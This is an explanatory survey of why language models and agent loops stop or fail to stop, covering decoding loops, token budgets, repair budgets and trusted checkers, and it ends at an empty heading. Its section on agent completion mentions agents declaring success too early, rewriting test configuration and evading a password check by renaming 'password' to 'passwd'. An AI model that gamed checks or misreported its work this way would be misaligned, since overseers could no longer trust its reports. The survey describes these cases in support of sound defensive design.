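The chance of never ending is the product of 1 − p over all steps, where p is the end-token probability at each step. Each factor is at most e^(−p), so the product is zero if the values of p add up to infinity. If their sum is finite, the values after some step add up to less than 1/2. A run that gets past that step is more likely than not to continue forever, and some runs do get past it unless p is 1 at that step or an earlier one.

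In a real model, the end-token probability depends on the text so far. The p in the theorem is then an average over all the texts that reach step t, which are too many for the average to be computed. But a lower bound on the end-token probability that holds for every text of a given length is enough to prove tightness, provided that the bounds for all lengths add up to infinity.

Du and colleagues find such a bound for every transformer with a fixed number of layers, the architecture behind most current language models. The first layer's input vectors come from a finite vocabulary and bounded position values, so they lie in a bounded region. Attention, which combines information from different positions, takes weighted averages, and an average cannot be larger than the largest vector in it. The other operations in each layer are continuous and act on one position at a time, so they also keep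 the vectors within a bounded region, however long the text is. The end-token probability therefore never falls below some fixed ε > 0, so the model is tight and the expected length of its output is at most 1/ε tokens.

The proof doesn't say how large ε is. If it were 10^-12, the limit on the expected length would be a trillion tokens.

Recurrent networks, an older architecture, update a hidden state after every token. They are tight if the function that computes the state has bounded values. Otherwise, the state can grow and make the end token's probability fall too fast. In one example from Du and colleagues, the state counts the tokens, so the end-token probability is 1/(e^t + 1), starting from t = 0, and about 30% of runs never end. In another of their examples, the state grows like the logarithm of t. The end-token probability is then 1/(t + 1), as in the second row of the table, so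 the network is tight.

### How the choice of tokens can break the guarantee

The theorem for transformers assumes that the program samples each token with the probability the model gives it. Many programs restrict the choice, because unlikely tokens often spoil the text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling chooses among the k most probable. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, chooses among the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

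Suppose a model has only three tokens and always assigns a probability of 0.6 to "a", 0.39 to "b" and 0.01 to the end token. Plain sampling ends after 100 tokens on average. Greedy decoding outputs "a" forever. Top-k sampling with k = 2 and top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 both exclude the end token at every step, so they generate a mixture of "a" and "b" forever.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that a tight neural network can run forever under some decoding methods. Their network always ranks the end token last, so any method that drops at least the lowest-ranked token never stops. They also tested networks trained on Wikipedia text. Nobody can observe an endless run, so they counted runs far longer than any training text, and found some.

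One remedy is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step. Removing other tokens can only raise its probability, so if the model's own end-token probability never falls below some fixed positive value, the text ends with probability one. This doesn't help greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. For greedy decoding, Welleck and colleagues changed the model so that the combined probability of all the other tokens shrinks by at least a fraction ε at every step. With ε = 0.0001, that combined probability falls below one half within about 6,930 steps. The end token is then the most probable, so greedy decoding must choose it. This effectively limits the text's length and can end it before it is finished.

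### When a repetition becomes permanent

A model that has repeated a passage several times usually assigns a higher probability to repeating it again. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows when a sampler can still leave such a loop. With a top-p threshold above one half, the loop's next token is the only candidate exactly when its probability is at least the threshold. If this holds at every position in the loop and continues to hold, the sampler can never choose a different token, so the loop is permanent.

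For example, suppose a loop is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token in it a probability of 0.92. With plain sampling, the loop repeats again with probability 0.92^20, or about 19%, but with a threshold of 0.9 it is certain to repeat.

Chen and Wang tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on sentences and short structured passages repeated up to 200 times. With top-p sampling at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model, allowed no exit at any point in the last ten repetitions. Plain sampling always left an exit.

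A model's chance of stopping may be above zero but still too small to matter. In another test, Qwen3-4B wrote 360 pieces of structured text, such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With moderately low randomness and no tokens removed, 53 looped until the limit, compared with 59 under the recommended settings. Termination had probability one in the first case, but this made little practical difference.

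Some programs discourage loops by lowering the score of any token that would extend a repetition. Chen and Wang prove that a penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the probability at which a loop becomes permanent. A penalty of at most 3, subtracted from the log-odds, raises that threshold from 0.9 to 0.9945. After 200 repetitions, the typical probability of the next token was above 0.997 in every model they tested, so this penalty would not have been enough.

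A penalty that grows with each repetition eventually overcomes any preference for repeating, as long as the program looks back far enough and the model gives some probability to tokens it hasn't used. When Chen and Wang added such a penalty to DRY, a widely used repetition penalty, the number of loops that reached the limit fell from 150 to 0 in 1,800 generations. But DRY also suppresses repetition that users ask for. With or without the addition, it reduced the success rate on requests for verbatim repetition from above 90% to about 10%. Even after leaving a loop, the model may continue with something else instead of stopping.

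### Reasoning models that loop

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before its answer, which gives it more opportunities to get stuck in a loop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word), and at 0 the model always chooses the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. A response counted as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

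All the models looped at low temperatures, and how often they did so depended on the model and the problem:

| Comparison at low temperature | Looping in the first | Looping in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, and with 32 billion | 76% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B, and its teacher QwQ-32B | 30% | 4% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B on the hardest problems, and on the easiest | 51% | 13% |

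A distilled model, or student, learns from text that a larger model, its teacher, wrote. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues identify errors in learning as a key cause of looping. When they had the teacher continue the text that OpenThinker3-1.5B had written just before one loop, the teacher made progress, again with greedy decoding.

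They propose two ways such errors lead to loops. In the first, the useful next step is hard to learn and an unhelpful one is easy. Suppose the teacher takes the right step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student can't tell the right step from four others, it splits the 70% evenly among all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time. Small transformers looped this way when they were trained, with the same 70% and 30%, to find paths through a star-shaped graph.

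In the second, the model makes a small error and repeats it whenever a similar decision comes up. When asked for the number of eight-digit arrangements divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times.

Looping largely disappeared at high temperatures, but the students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap that helps a model out of a loop without correcting what it has learned. Top-p (nucleus) sampling also helps only partly. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured how many failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems kept returning to a line of reasoning already found to be wrong. The share was 83% with greedy decoding and 48% with top-p sampling for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 52% and 38% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

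### Do larger and newer models still loop?

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a test called LoopBench from 700 tasks of the kinds that tend to cause loops, including long division, square roots, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. Contest problems caused far fewer loops at the same settings:

| Model | Looping on LoopBench | Looping on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
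| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 62.0% | 6.7% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 56.3% | 10.0% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 27.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 30.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 5.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking | 4.7% | 0% |

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family looped less. The table fits both findings, since looping falls with size among the distilled models but not among the Qwen3 models. Qwen3's loops on LoopBench were also mostly repeated digits in long calculations. Such loops were common in all types of model and persisted even at a temperature of 1. Repeated sentences were mainly a problem for reasoning models.

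Duan and colleagues trace those repeated sentences to an impasse, in which the model can't solve the problem but keeps trying. Words such as "But" and "Wait" become frequent, and the model restates the same ideas in different words before it begins to repeat itself exactly. Attention then falls mostly on recent text, which is already repetitive, and this sustains the loop. Duan and colleagues used the early signs to predict many loops before exact repetition began.

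Some models released in 2026 still loop. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 models by asking them for long factual lists at the default sampling settings. The worst case was the smallest model's list of the 88 constellations, which looped in 7 of 8 runs. On new prompts and random seeds, the four models together looped in 46 of 384 runs, and editing a few internal components reduced this to 12. When allowed more tokens, the edited versions of the two larger models could still generate thousands of them revising a fact they couldn't recall, but the wording changed each time, so a penalty on exact repetition would have little effect.

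The closed models in these tests, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, so the results don't show how often current ones loop.

### Networks that learn when to halt

Some networks repeat a block of layers instead of writing out their reasoning, and they too need a signal to stop. Adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves introduced in 2016, and PonderNet, from 2021, both train an extra module to produce a halting probability, and both penalize extra passes during training. The penalty discourages long runs on the training problems, but it doesn't cap the number of passes on an unfamiliar input.

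Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, trained a network of this kind by modifying a language model with 24 layers and about half a billion parameters so that it applies its middle eight layers repeatedly. The task describes five boxes, each holding a different item, and a series of moves that either swap two items or do nothing. The model must work out where every item ends up. Training used at most 32 moves and taught the model to process one move per iteration, so that after n iterations it holds the positions after n moves. The program also rescales the internal values after each iteration to stop them from drifting.

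The model learns to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it has finished. At each iteration where "Yes" has a probability above 0.5, the program looks at a window of eight iterations starting there. If "Yes" is above 0.5 in at least six of them, the program stops and returns the answer from the first. Wang and colleagues compared this rule with others on 512 moves, 16 times the training length:

| When the program reads the answer | All five boxes right, 512 moves |
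|---|---|
| After exactly 512 iterations, with the number supplied | 93.2% |
| First "Yes" confirmed by 6 of 8 iterations | 92.9% |
| First "Yes" confirmed by 8 of 8 iterations | 90.3% |
| First "Yes", without confirmation | 77.8% |

At 256 moves, 8 times the training length, the six-of-eight rule was right 98.7% of the time on average across six separately trained copies of the model. At 512 moves, the copies' accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

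The choice of iteration matters because the model doesn't keep its answer. On 512 moves, accuracy fell almost to zero within a few iterations of the right stopping point, so a program that ran extra iterations for safety would lose the answer. Training the model to hold its final answer through extra iterations made things worse, leaving accuracy below 1% at this length.

No theorem guarantees that the "Yes" signal will appear, so the program still needs a limit on iterations to be certain of stopping. For this task, an ordinary program can set the limit by counting the moves in the input, because the model needs one iteration per move. The number of moves left is then a ranking function, and the learned signal is unnecessary. A learned signal is more useful when nobody can calculate the number of steps in advance, but this method depends on tasks with a clear sequence of steps. Finding connections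 in a graph has no such sequence, and a model trained the same way on that task did not generalize far beyond the training length.

### What a token budget leaves unfinished

A token budget ends every generation, regardless of the model or how the program chooses tokens. But the model may use up the budget before it reaches the answer.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, measured how often seven open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters run out of tokens before they finish reasoning. Each model used greedy decoding and had 32,000 tokens per programming task. For several combinations of model and test, more than half of the runs reached the limit before the model finished reasoning and returned no program. Such runs were rare on simple tasks for most models and much more common on contest problems. Of the runs that reached the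 limit while reasoning, 94% contained a repetition loop, so a larger budget would probably have produced more repetition instead of an answer. Greedy decoding encourages loops, so these rates may be lower at the settings developers recommend.

Several models also ran out of tokens on a test that didn't need a long answer, where they only had to find an input that would make a short function return a given value.

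For models that often ran out of tokens, switching the reasoning off could work about as well, because the model then reached an answer. A program could also divide the budget, for example by stopping the reasoning after 24,000 of 32,000 tokens and making the model use the rest for its answer. Twist and colleagues found that ending the reasoning at a set point could improve results for these models, while prompting them to reason less had inconsistent effects. The forced answer may still be wrong, since it rests on unfinished reasoning.

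A missing answer is easy to notice, but if the budget runs out in the middle of an answer, a user could mistake the fragment for a complete one. For example, a list might stop after 60 of 88 constellations, or a program might lack its final check. The software that runs the model can detect whether the model stopped at the end token or at the limit, so it can mark answers cut off at the limit as unfinished.

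An end token doesn't show that the answer is right, because the model produces it the same way as any other token. Even a list that reaches its last entry can be wrong. In one of the Gemma 4 runs, the numbering reached 88, but the last 41 entries were all the constellation Volans.

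## How can an agent that calls a model in a loop be made to stop, and only when its work is done?

An agent loop is certain to stop if the surrounding program limits the number of rounds and every round stops. If a failure can send the agent back to steps it has already finished, the program also needs a limit on the total number of repairs that never resets. Neither limit shows that the work is done. Something outside the model's control has to check the result, and that check may still accept bad work.

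### An exit that depends on the model

In the simplest agent loop, the program carries out each tool request the model makes, such as a web search, and stops when a reply contains no request.

A token limit ends each call even if the model never produces its end token, but nothing limits the number of calls. Whether the loop exits depends on the model's output, so the loop has no known ranking function.

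*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a loop of this kind in the Bisheng project. The code calls a model and checks why the reply ended. If the model asked for a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and calls the model again. A "break" statement exits only the inner loop over the tool requests in one reply, not the outer loop that calls the model. Each round lengthens the conversation, so each call costs more than the last. A user, or a document that the agent reads, may be able to trigger the repetition.

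### Searching published code for unbounded loops

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for such loops by reading code without running it. It doesn't try to decide whether a loop would really run forever, which no method can do for every program. Instead, it looks for loops that no limit covers:

1. It translates each project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits. Many developers build agents with frameworks, which are libraries that can hide the loop. In LangGraph, for example, a developer defines steps and links between them, and the loop may exist only as a cycle of links.
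2. It joins these parts into a graph and finds the groups of steps that can lead back to themselves.
3. It keeps the cycles that an agent can reach and that repeat costly actions or keep adding to stored data.
4. It discards any cycle with a limit that covers it. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.
5. A language model reviews the remaining candidates and can discard some, but cannot add any.

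The first four steps took 6,549 Python repositories and produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. The language model reduced these to 74 alerts. Two authors then read the code behind each alert, and the team confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects.

| What repeats without a limit | Confirmed loops |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Turns in a conversation among several agents | 14 |
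| Steps in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 |
| Agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

In one of the retry loops, a planner asks the model for a plan until it gets one it can read and accept. The code ignores reading errors and asks again, so a model that always formats its plans badly would keep the loop running forever. An assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and trying again, also without a limit.

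"Confirmed" means that the authors agreed after reading the code, without running the projects to see whether they looped. Nothing in these programs forces them to stop, but in ordinary use the model may end most of the loops after a few rounds.

The study also doesn't show how common the fault is. To look for missed cases, Hou and colleagues ran two simpler methods on the 264 projects with candidates. One used a coding agent to examine each project as a whole, and the other used a language model to read individual files. These methods flagged 239 further places, and the researchers confirmed that 7 of them were unbounded loops that IAL-Scan had missed. They didn't run this comparison on the other 6,285 projects. IAL-Scan's results also vary between runs because it uses a language model. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, it reported 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops.

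### A limit in the wrong place

All the main frameworks let developers limit the number of turns or steps, but a limit works only if it covers the whole cycle. Suppose that one agent writes a report in at most 10 turns, a second agent assesses it, and the program repeats both until the second agent approves. Each writing run stops, but the program could repeat the cycle forever if the second agent never approves. Someone who finds the 10-turn limit in the code could wrongly conclude that the program must stop.

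IAL-Scan's six false alarms were all real cycles with limits that the tool failed to detect. One limit was a framework's default of three iterations, which didn't need to appear in the project's own code, and others were counters outside the loop body. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set a default budget for the whole cycle and warn developers about any cycle without one.

### What a round counter proves

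The simplest limit is a counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of attempts. If nothing resets the counter, the number of attempts left is a ranking function, so the loop must stop.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves termination for loops in which an agent makes an attempt and a separate program checks the result. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) proves it for loops in which one model writes a draft and another criticises it. Both proofs hold whatever the models write, even if an adversary chooses every word.

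They do rely on each attempt ending, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their own system didn't enforce this properly. All 69 of its ready-made loops had a declared time limit, but the program checked the time only between attempts. One loop with a limit of 120 seconds spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt, until an unrelated default stopped it. After enforcing the limits during attempts, the researchers found that 65 of the loops allowed only 60 seconds for ten attempts, although real agents had taken a median of 48 seconds for one.

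The counter also doesn't guarantee that the attempts achieve anything. In another of their loops, the agent program lacked a required setting and returned nothing each time. The loop used up its attempts and stopped, as the theorem guarantees, but its log made it look as if an agent had tried and failed.

Nor does the counter pick out the best attempt. Shrivastava let a small model revise its answers to 60 questions for up to six rounds, and the same model scored each answer from 0 to 1:

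| When the loop stops | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always after six rounds | 6.0 | 0.670 |
| When the meaning has barely changed for two rounds | 3.9 | 0.666 |
| After the first draft | 1.0 | 0.700 |
| At the best-scoring round, chosen afterwards | 2.7 | 0.785 |

All four rules guarantee termination, and the second used 38% fewer tokens than the first with no detectable loss of quality. None of the practical rules came close to the result in the last row, which requires a score for every round. Part of that gap may be noise, because the highest of several unreliable scores tends to be an overestimate. The questions had short answers that often needed no revision, so the test is weak evidence about longer tasks.

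### When a repair refills the budgets

Larger agent systems divide a task into steps. Bhardwaj and colleagues represent such a system as a graph in which each node has its own agent, check and attempt limit. A node starts only after the nodes it depends on have finished. If the testing node keeps failing, the fault may lie in an earlier design node, so the system can go back and rerun that node and everything that depends on it. This repair restores the attempts of the rerun nodes, because they could not run without them. The number of attempts left can therefore rise, so the argument from the counter no longer proves that the system stops.

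An obvious remedy is to limit how many repairs each node can order. But suppose that nodes P and Q can each restart the other, that each may do so once, and that restarting a node refills its repair budget as well as its attempts:

| Event | Repairs left for P | Repairs left for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| P fails and restarts Q | 0 | 1 |
| Q fails and restarts P | 1 | 0 |
| P fails and restarts Q | 0 | 1 |

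The last two events can alternate forever, although neither node ever exceeds its limit.

Bhardwaj and colleagues blame the separate budgets, but the refilling matters just as much. Without it, P and Q could trigger only two repairs between them. The graphs that Bhardwaj and colleagues use also rule out this exact pair, because a node can restart only nodes that it depends on, and two nodes cannot depend on each other. But a node that restarts an earlier one also runs again, and if that refilled its repair budget, a single node that always failed could keep the system running forever.

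### One repair budget for the whole graph

Bhardwaj and colleagues give the whole graph a single repair budget R, which is never refilled. Their proof uses the pair (repairs left, attempts left), compared by the first number and then, if those are equal, by the second, as in Manna and Waldinger's version of Euclid's algorithm. Each attempt lowers the second number without changing the first, and each repair lowers the first, though it may raise the second. The pair therefore decreases with every attempt and every repair, which cannot go on forever. Starting a node changes neither number, but each node starts at most once between repairs, so the number of starts is also finite.

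The proof also gives a limit on the total number of attempts. The system makes one pass through the graph at the start and at most one more after each repair, so there are at most R + 1 passes. In each pass, a node uses at most its own attempt limit. The total is therefore at most

(R + 1) × (sum of the nodes' attempt limits)

Take three nodes for design, coding and testing, with four attempts each and R = 2. The limit is 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. A run in which the tests never pass might go like this:

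| Event | Repairs left | Attempts left | Attempts made so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Design takes 1 attempt, coding takes 2, testing fails 4 times | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| First repair, back to design | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| The same results again | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Second repair, back to design | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| The same results again, and the run stops | 0 | 5 | 21 |

The run would reach 36 only if design and coding needed all four attempts in every pass. If repairs went back only as far as coding, design would run once, and the limit would be 4 + 3 × 8 = 28. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer the looser formula because an operator can work it out from the settings before the run, without tracing which nodes each repair affects.

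However, one attempt can include many model calls. If each attempt is an agent run of up to 50 calls, 36 attempts allow up to 1,800 calls. The theorem also excludes runs that wait for a person's approval, since the person may never reply.

The count of repairs must also survive a crash. If the program kept it only in memory, every restart would reset it to zero, so Bhardwaj and colleagues' program computes it from a permanent log. When they removed this feature to check whether their tests would detect the change, the test run never finished.

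### How many attempts should a run need?

The limit of 36 is a worst case. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates an average, for a system in which a language model works with a formal verifier. The work has to pass four stages in order: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants, and proving the required properties with an automatic solver. Each attempt at a stage passes with probability δ, and the system repeats the stage until it passes. A stage therefore takes 1/δ attempts on average, and all four take 4/δ. If δ is 0.2, the expected total is 20 attempts.

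(Dantas and colleagues also derive the formula 4/δ − 3. It cannot be right for four stages in a row, because with δ = 1 it gives one attempt instead of four.)

They assume that δ is constant and that attempts are independent, but the upper limit holds as long as every attempt has at least probability δ of passing, whatever happened before. The number of stages left is then a ranking supermartingale. It starts at 4 and falls by at least δ per attempt on average, so the expected number of attempts is at most 4/δ.

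The average does not limit how many attempts a single run can take. With a constant δ of 0.2 and independent attempts, about 41% of runs need more than 20 attempts, 2.8% need more than 40, and 0.1% need more than 60. Dantas and colleagues found that their formula closely matched more than 90,000 simulated runs. However, the simulations used the same probability model as the formula, so they check the arithmetic but provide no evidence about how language models behave.

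In practice, a failure may send the work back to an earlier stage. If the solver finds an error in the code, for example, the system has to change the code and compile it again. In the extreme case, where every failure leads back to the first stage, the system needs four successes in a row, which takes 780 attempts on average instead of 20 when δ = 0.2.

The assumption of a minimum chance of success also fails for a task that the model cannot do. Suppose that the chance of passing each stage is 0.5 for 90% of tasks and zero for the rest. One task in ten then never finishes, so the expected number of attempts is infinite. The formula would wrongly give 8.9 if it were applied to the average chance of success on a first attempt, which is 0.45. Even when the model can do the task, its attempts may not be independent, because a model that has made a mistake once may repeat it each time.

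Nobody can confirm a minimum δ for a new task in advance, but repeated failures are evidence against it. If δ were at least 0.2, the probability of 20 failures in a row at one stage would be at most about 1%, so a program could give up after such a streak. Dantas and colleagues suggest monitoring the success rate and clearing the model's context or changing its temperature when the rate drops. These measures may help a model that is stuck, but not one that lacks the ability to do the task, so the program still needs a fixed limit.

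### Who decides that the work is done?

Many agent programs treat the work as done when the agent reports that it is. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an agent system that DeepSeek released in August 2026, whose documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent check for later. They also cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues of embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. In that study, agents that achieved their goals about equally often differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in measured success, because some didn't recognise that they had finished and others reported success too early.

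Bhardwaj and colleagues let a separate check decide whether the work is done. The agent cannot edit the check or its reference data, and the check reads the finished files but not the agent's account of them. Their program reports "done" at only one point, immediately after the check returns "pass" and the program logs that result. No other part of the loop acts on the agent's claims. So if a whole graph reports "done", the log contains a pass for every node.

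An agent that cannot change the tests that check its work may still be able to add a configuration file that determines which tests run. The program therefore looks for such files after every attempt and stops the run if it finds one.

A check also needs a third result, "error", besides "pass" and "reject". If the check cannot read a file that the agent was supposed to produce, it should reject the work so that the agent can try again. If it cannot read a file that contains its own reference data, another attempt cannot help, and the run should stop with an error. The list of files that the agent may not touch already separates the two cases. Before this rule was adopted, 24 of the checks reported an error when the agent's work was empty or unreadable, which ended runs that could have continued.

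The theorem proves only that a check passed, and the check may have been wrong. A pass also applies only to the files as they were when the check ran, and a later node might change them.

### How often do the checks accept bad work?

Some tasks allow an exact check, for instance when the answer comes with a formal certificate. Most of the 69 tasks in *Bounded Loops* don't, and their checks test a few properties that good work should have. In this preprint, the authors test their own system, and they wrote the tasks, the checks and many of the test cases.

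One check on a set of accounts required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty file meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts. Another check, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched for citations using a list of known law reports, so it never examined a citation to a report that wasn't on the list.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 faults in their checks. In 34 cases the check accepted bad work, in 2 it rejected good work, and in 11 it reported an error when it should have rejected the work. They describe all 47 as checks that pass when the work is absent, but that description fits only some of the 34. In one of the 34 that it doesn't fit, an agent got past a search for exposed passwords by renaming "password" to "passwd".

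To test the checks, the authors made 171 bad versions of finished work that had passed, by emptying files or replacing their contents with spaces or filler text. Five AI coding agents, which saw each task's purpose but not its check, wrote another 38. After the authors repaired the faults, the checks accepted none of the 209, so the rate at which they wrongly accept such work is below 1.8% with 95% confidence.

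The repairs had targeted these kinds of damage, so the authors left the checks unchanged and tested them on a new kind. They kept the structure of the work and removed its content, leaving headings with no text or functions that did nothing. This time the checks accepted 14 of 60 bad versions (23.3%), including a data-processing agreement with all its clause headings and no clauses. The authors had already repaired this fault in the check for another type of document, but not in three similar checks.

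The 23.3% depends on which damaged versions the authors excluded. The checks accepted 21 of 67 damaged versions, and the authors reviewed those 21 and excluded 7 because the work still met the task's requirement. They don't report a similar review of the 46 that the checks rejected. If some of those were also acceptable, excluding them would raise the error rate on bad work above 23.3%. Neither this figure nor the zero estimates how often the checks fail in ordinary use, because agents' real mistakes may differ from deliberate damage.

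Where no simple check captures the requirement, a second model could judge the work. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow this only if the original check stays in place and the work must pass both. Adding the judge then cannot increase the share of bad work that the system accepts, even if someone manipulates the judge. It can increase the share of good work that the system rejects, so more runs can reach their limit without an accepted result.

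More attempts give bad work more chances to pass. Suppose that an agent always produces bad work and that the check wrongly accepts 5% of it, independently each time. The chance of accepting bad work is 5% with one attempt, 19% with four, and 46% with twelve, which is the number one node in the three-pass example could use. A fixed check returns the same result on the same file, so these figures apply only if the agent changes its work between attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the error rate may rise over a run as the agent adapts to the rejections. At a constant 5%, a loop with no limit would stop with probability one on a task that the model cannot do, after 20 attempts on average and always with a wrong answer.

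## Can a learned component go unproved if every output is checked?

A learned component can go unproved if every output is checked, but only for the property that the checker tests. The untrusted learner proposes an answer, a small trusted checker accepts or rejects it, and the system releases only accepted answers. This method doesn't guarantee that the learner will ever propose an acceptable answer or that the checker tests the right property.

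### What the checker guarantees

As in the greatest-common-divisor example, a sound checker ensures that every released answer meets the specification, whatever the network's weights are, even if they change through training while the system runs.

The weights still determine whether the system produces an answer, so the loop needs a budget to guarantee that it stops. The checker may also need a time limit. If it rejects every answer it cannot finish checking in time, it remains sound but rejects some correct answers.

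How much evidence the learner must supply depends on the claim. Take a formula with two variables and three clauses:

1. x₁ is true or x₂ is true.
2. x₁ is false or x₂ is true.
3. x₁ is true or x₂ is false.

To show that this formula has a solution, the learner only has to produce one. Setting both variables to true works, and the checker can confirm this with a single pass through the clauses.

Adding a fourth clause, "x₁ is false or x₂ is false", leaves the formula with no solution, which means that every assignment fails. There are only four assignments here, but a formula with n variables has 2^n, so in general the checker cannot try them all. The learner therefore has to supply a proof as the certificate. In this example, clauses 1 and 2 together force x₂ to be true, whatever x₁ is, while clauses 3 and 4 force it to be false, which is a contradiction. The checker confirms each deduction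 separately, without searching.

For some families of formulas, every certificate of this kind grows exponentially with the size of the formula. A learner's failure to find a solution does not prove that none exists, so without a certificate the system must return "unknown".

### Ranking functions learned from traces

A ranking function is a certificate of termination, and a neural network can represent such a function. In *Neural Termination Analysis*, Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021) built νTerm, a tool based on the principle that finding a proof is much harder than checking one. One of their examples is a loop that adds 1 to x while x is less than y or less than z.

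The loop stops when x reaches the larger of y and z, but no weighted sum of the three variables is a ranking function for it. For instance, y + z − x falls on every pass but has no lower limit, because z can be as negative as anyone likes while x is still below y. νTerm instead learns

f = max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0)

which is a network with two neurons, one for each term. It does so in three steps:

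1. νTerm runs the loop on random inputs and records the variables at the start of each pass.
2. It trains the network on pairs of successive states. The loss for a pair is max(f(next) − f(current) + 1, 0), which is zero exactly when f falls by at least 1. The design of the network prevents negative outputs, so training only has to make f fall.
3. It asks an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with arithmetic, to find a state in which the loop continues but f falls by less than 1. If the solver proves that there is no such state, f is a ranking function.

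In one run that starts from x = 5, y = −3 and z = 10, f takes the values 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The solver's result also covers infinitely many states that no run visited, and in this case a person can confirm that result too. While the loop continues, at least one of y − x and z − x is 1 or more. Adding 1 to x lowers that term by 1 and cannot raise the other.

Giacobbe and colleagues compared νTerm with three other tools on programs that all terminate, allowing 60 seconds for each program. They took 110 programs from existing collections and wrote another 14 with non-linear conditions or conditions joined by "or":

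| Tool | Proved, of 110 existing programs | Proved, of 14 new programs |
|---|---|---|
| AProVE | 98 | 3 |
| Ultimate | 95 | 1 |
| νTerm (average of five runs) | 84 | 13 |
| DynamiTe | 77 | 7 |

νTerm used a network with seven neurons. It did worse than the two strongest tools on the existing programs, and its large lead came on programs that its own developers had chosen, so the results support using it alongside the older tools.

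A loop may terminate even if the solver rejects the network. Suppose a loop runs while i is below 100, and a variable j always equals i. A network can learn max(100 − j, 0), which falls with each pass on every real run. But the solver also checks states where i and j differ, so it rejects the function unless someone supplies the invariant i = j. Other loops end too soon to give the network enough to learn from. For example, a loop that replaces x with 10 − 2x while x is positive never makes more than four passes.

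An accepted function can also fail to prove that a Java program terminates, because νTerm's solver treats integers as unbounded. Another of its test loops starts with a at 0 and adds 1 to a while 4a² ≤ n. νTerm proves that this loop terminates, which is true for mathematical integers. But Java's 32-bit arithmetic wraps around when a result is too large, so 4a² can never exceed the largest 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647. If n has that value, the loop never stops.

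### From programs to circuits

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to hardware designs. A circuit normally runs for as long as it has power, so engineers ask whether some required event keeps happening. For example, a counter that repeatedly counts from 0 to 7 may be required to always reach 7 again. A run breaks this requirement if, from some moment on, the counter never shows 7.

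The method combines the circuit with an automaton, a simple machine that tracks possible violations. The automaton may enter a marked state at any moment. This state represents the claim that 7 will never appear again. The automaton stays there until a 7 appears, so a violation would keep it there forever.

The ranking function must never rise, and it must fall at every step from a marked state. For the counter, it can be 8 before the automaton enters the marked state and 7 minus the counter's value afterwards. It then falls at every tick, and since it cannot fall forever, no run breaks the requirement.

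Training and checking work much as in νTerm, except that any counterexample the solver finds is used in another round of training. The solver also uses the circuit's fixed-width binary numbers, with the network converted to match, so its proofs account for wraparound.

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 194 standard hardware problems. With time limits below five hours, it completed on average 60% more of them than ABC and 34% more than nuXmv, two leading academic tools. It also completed 11% more than the leading commercial tool.

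### Language models that judge whether programs stop

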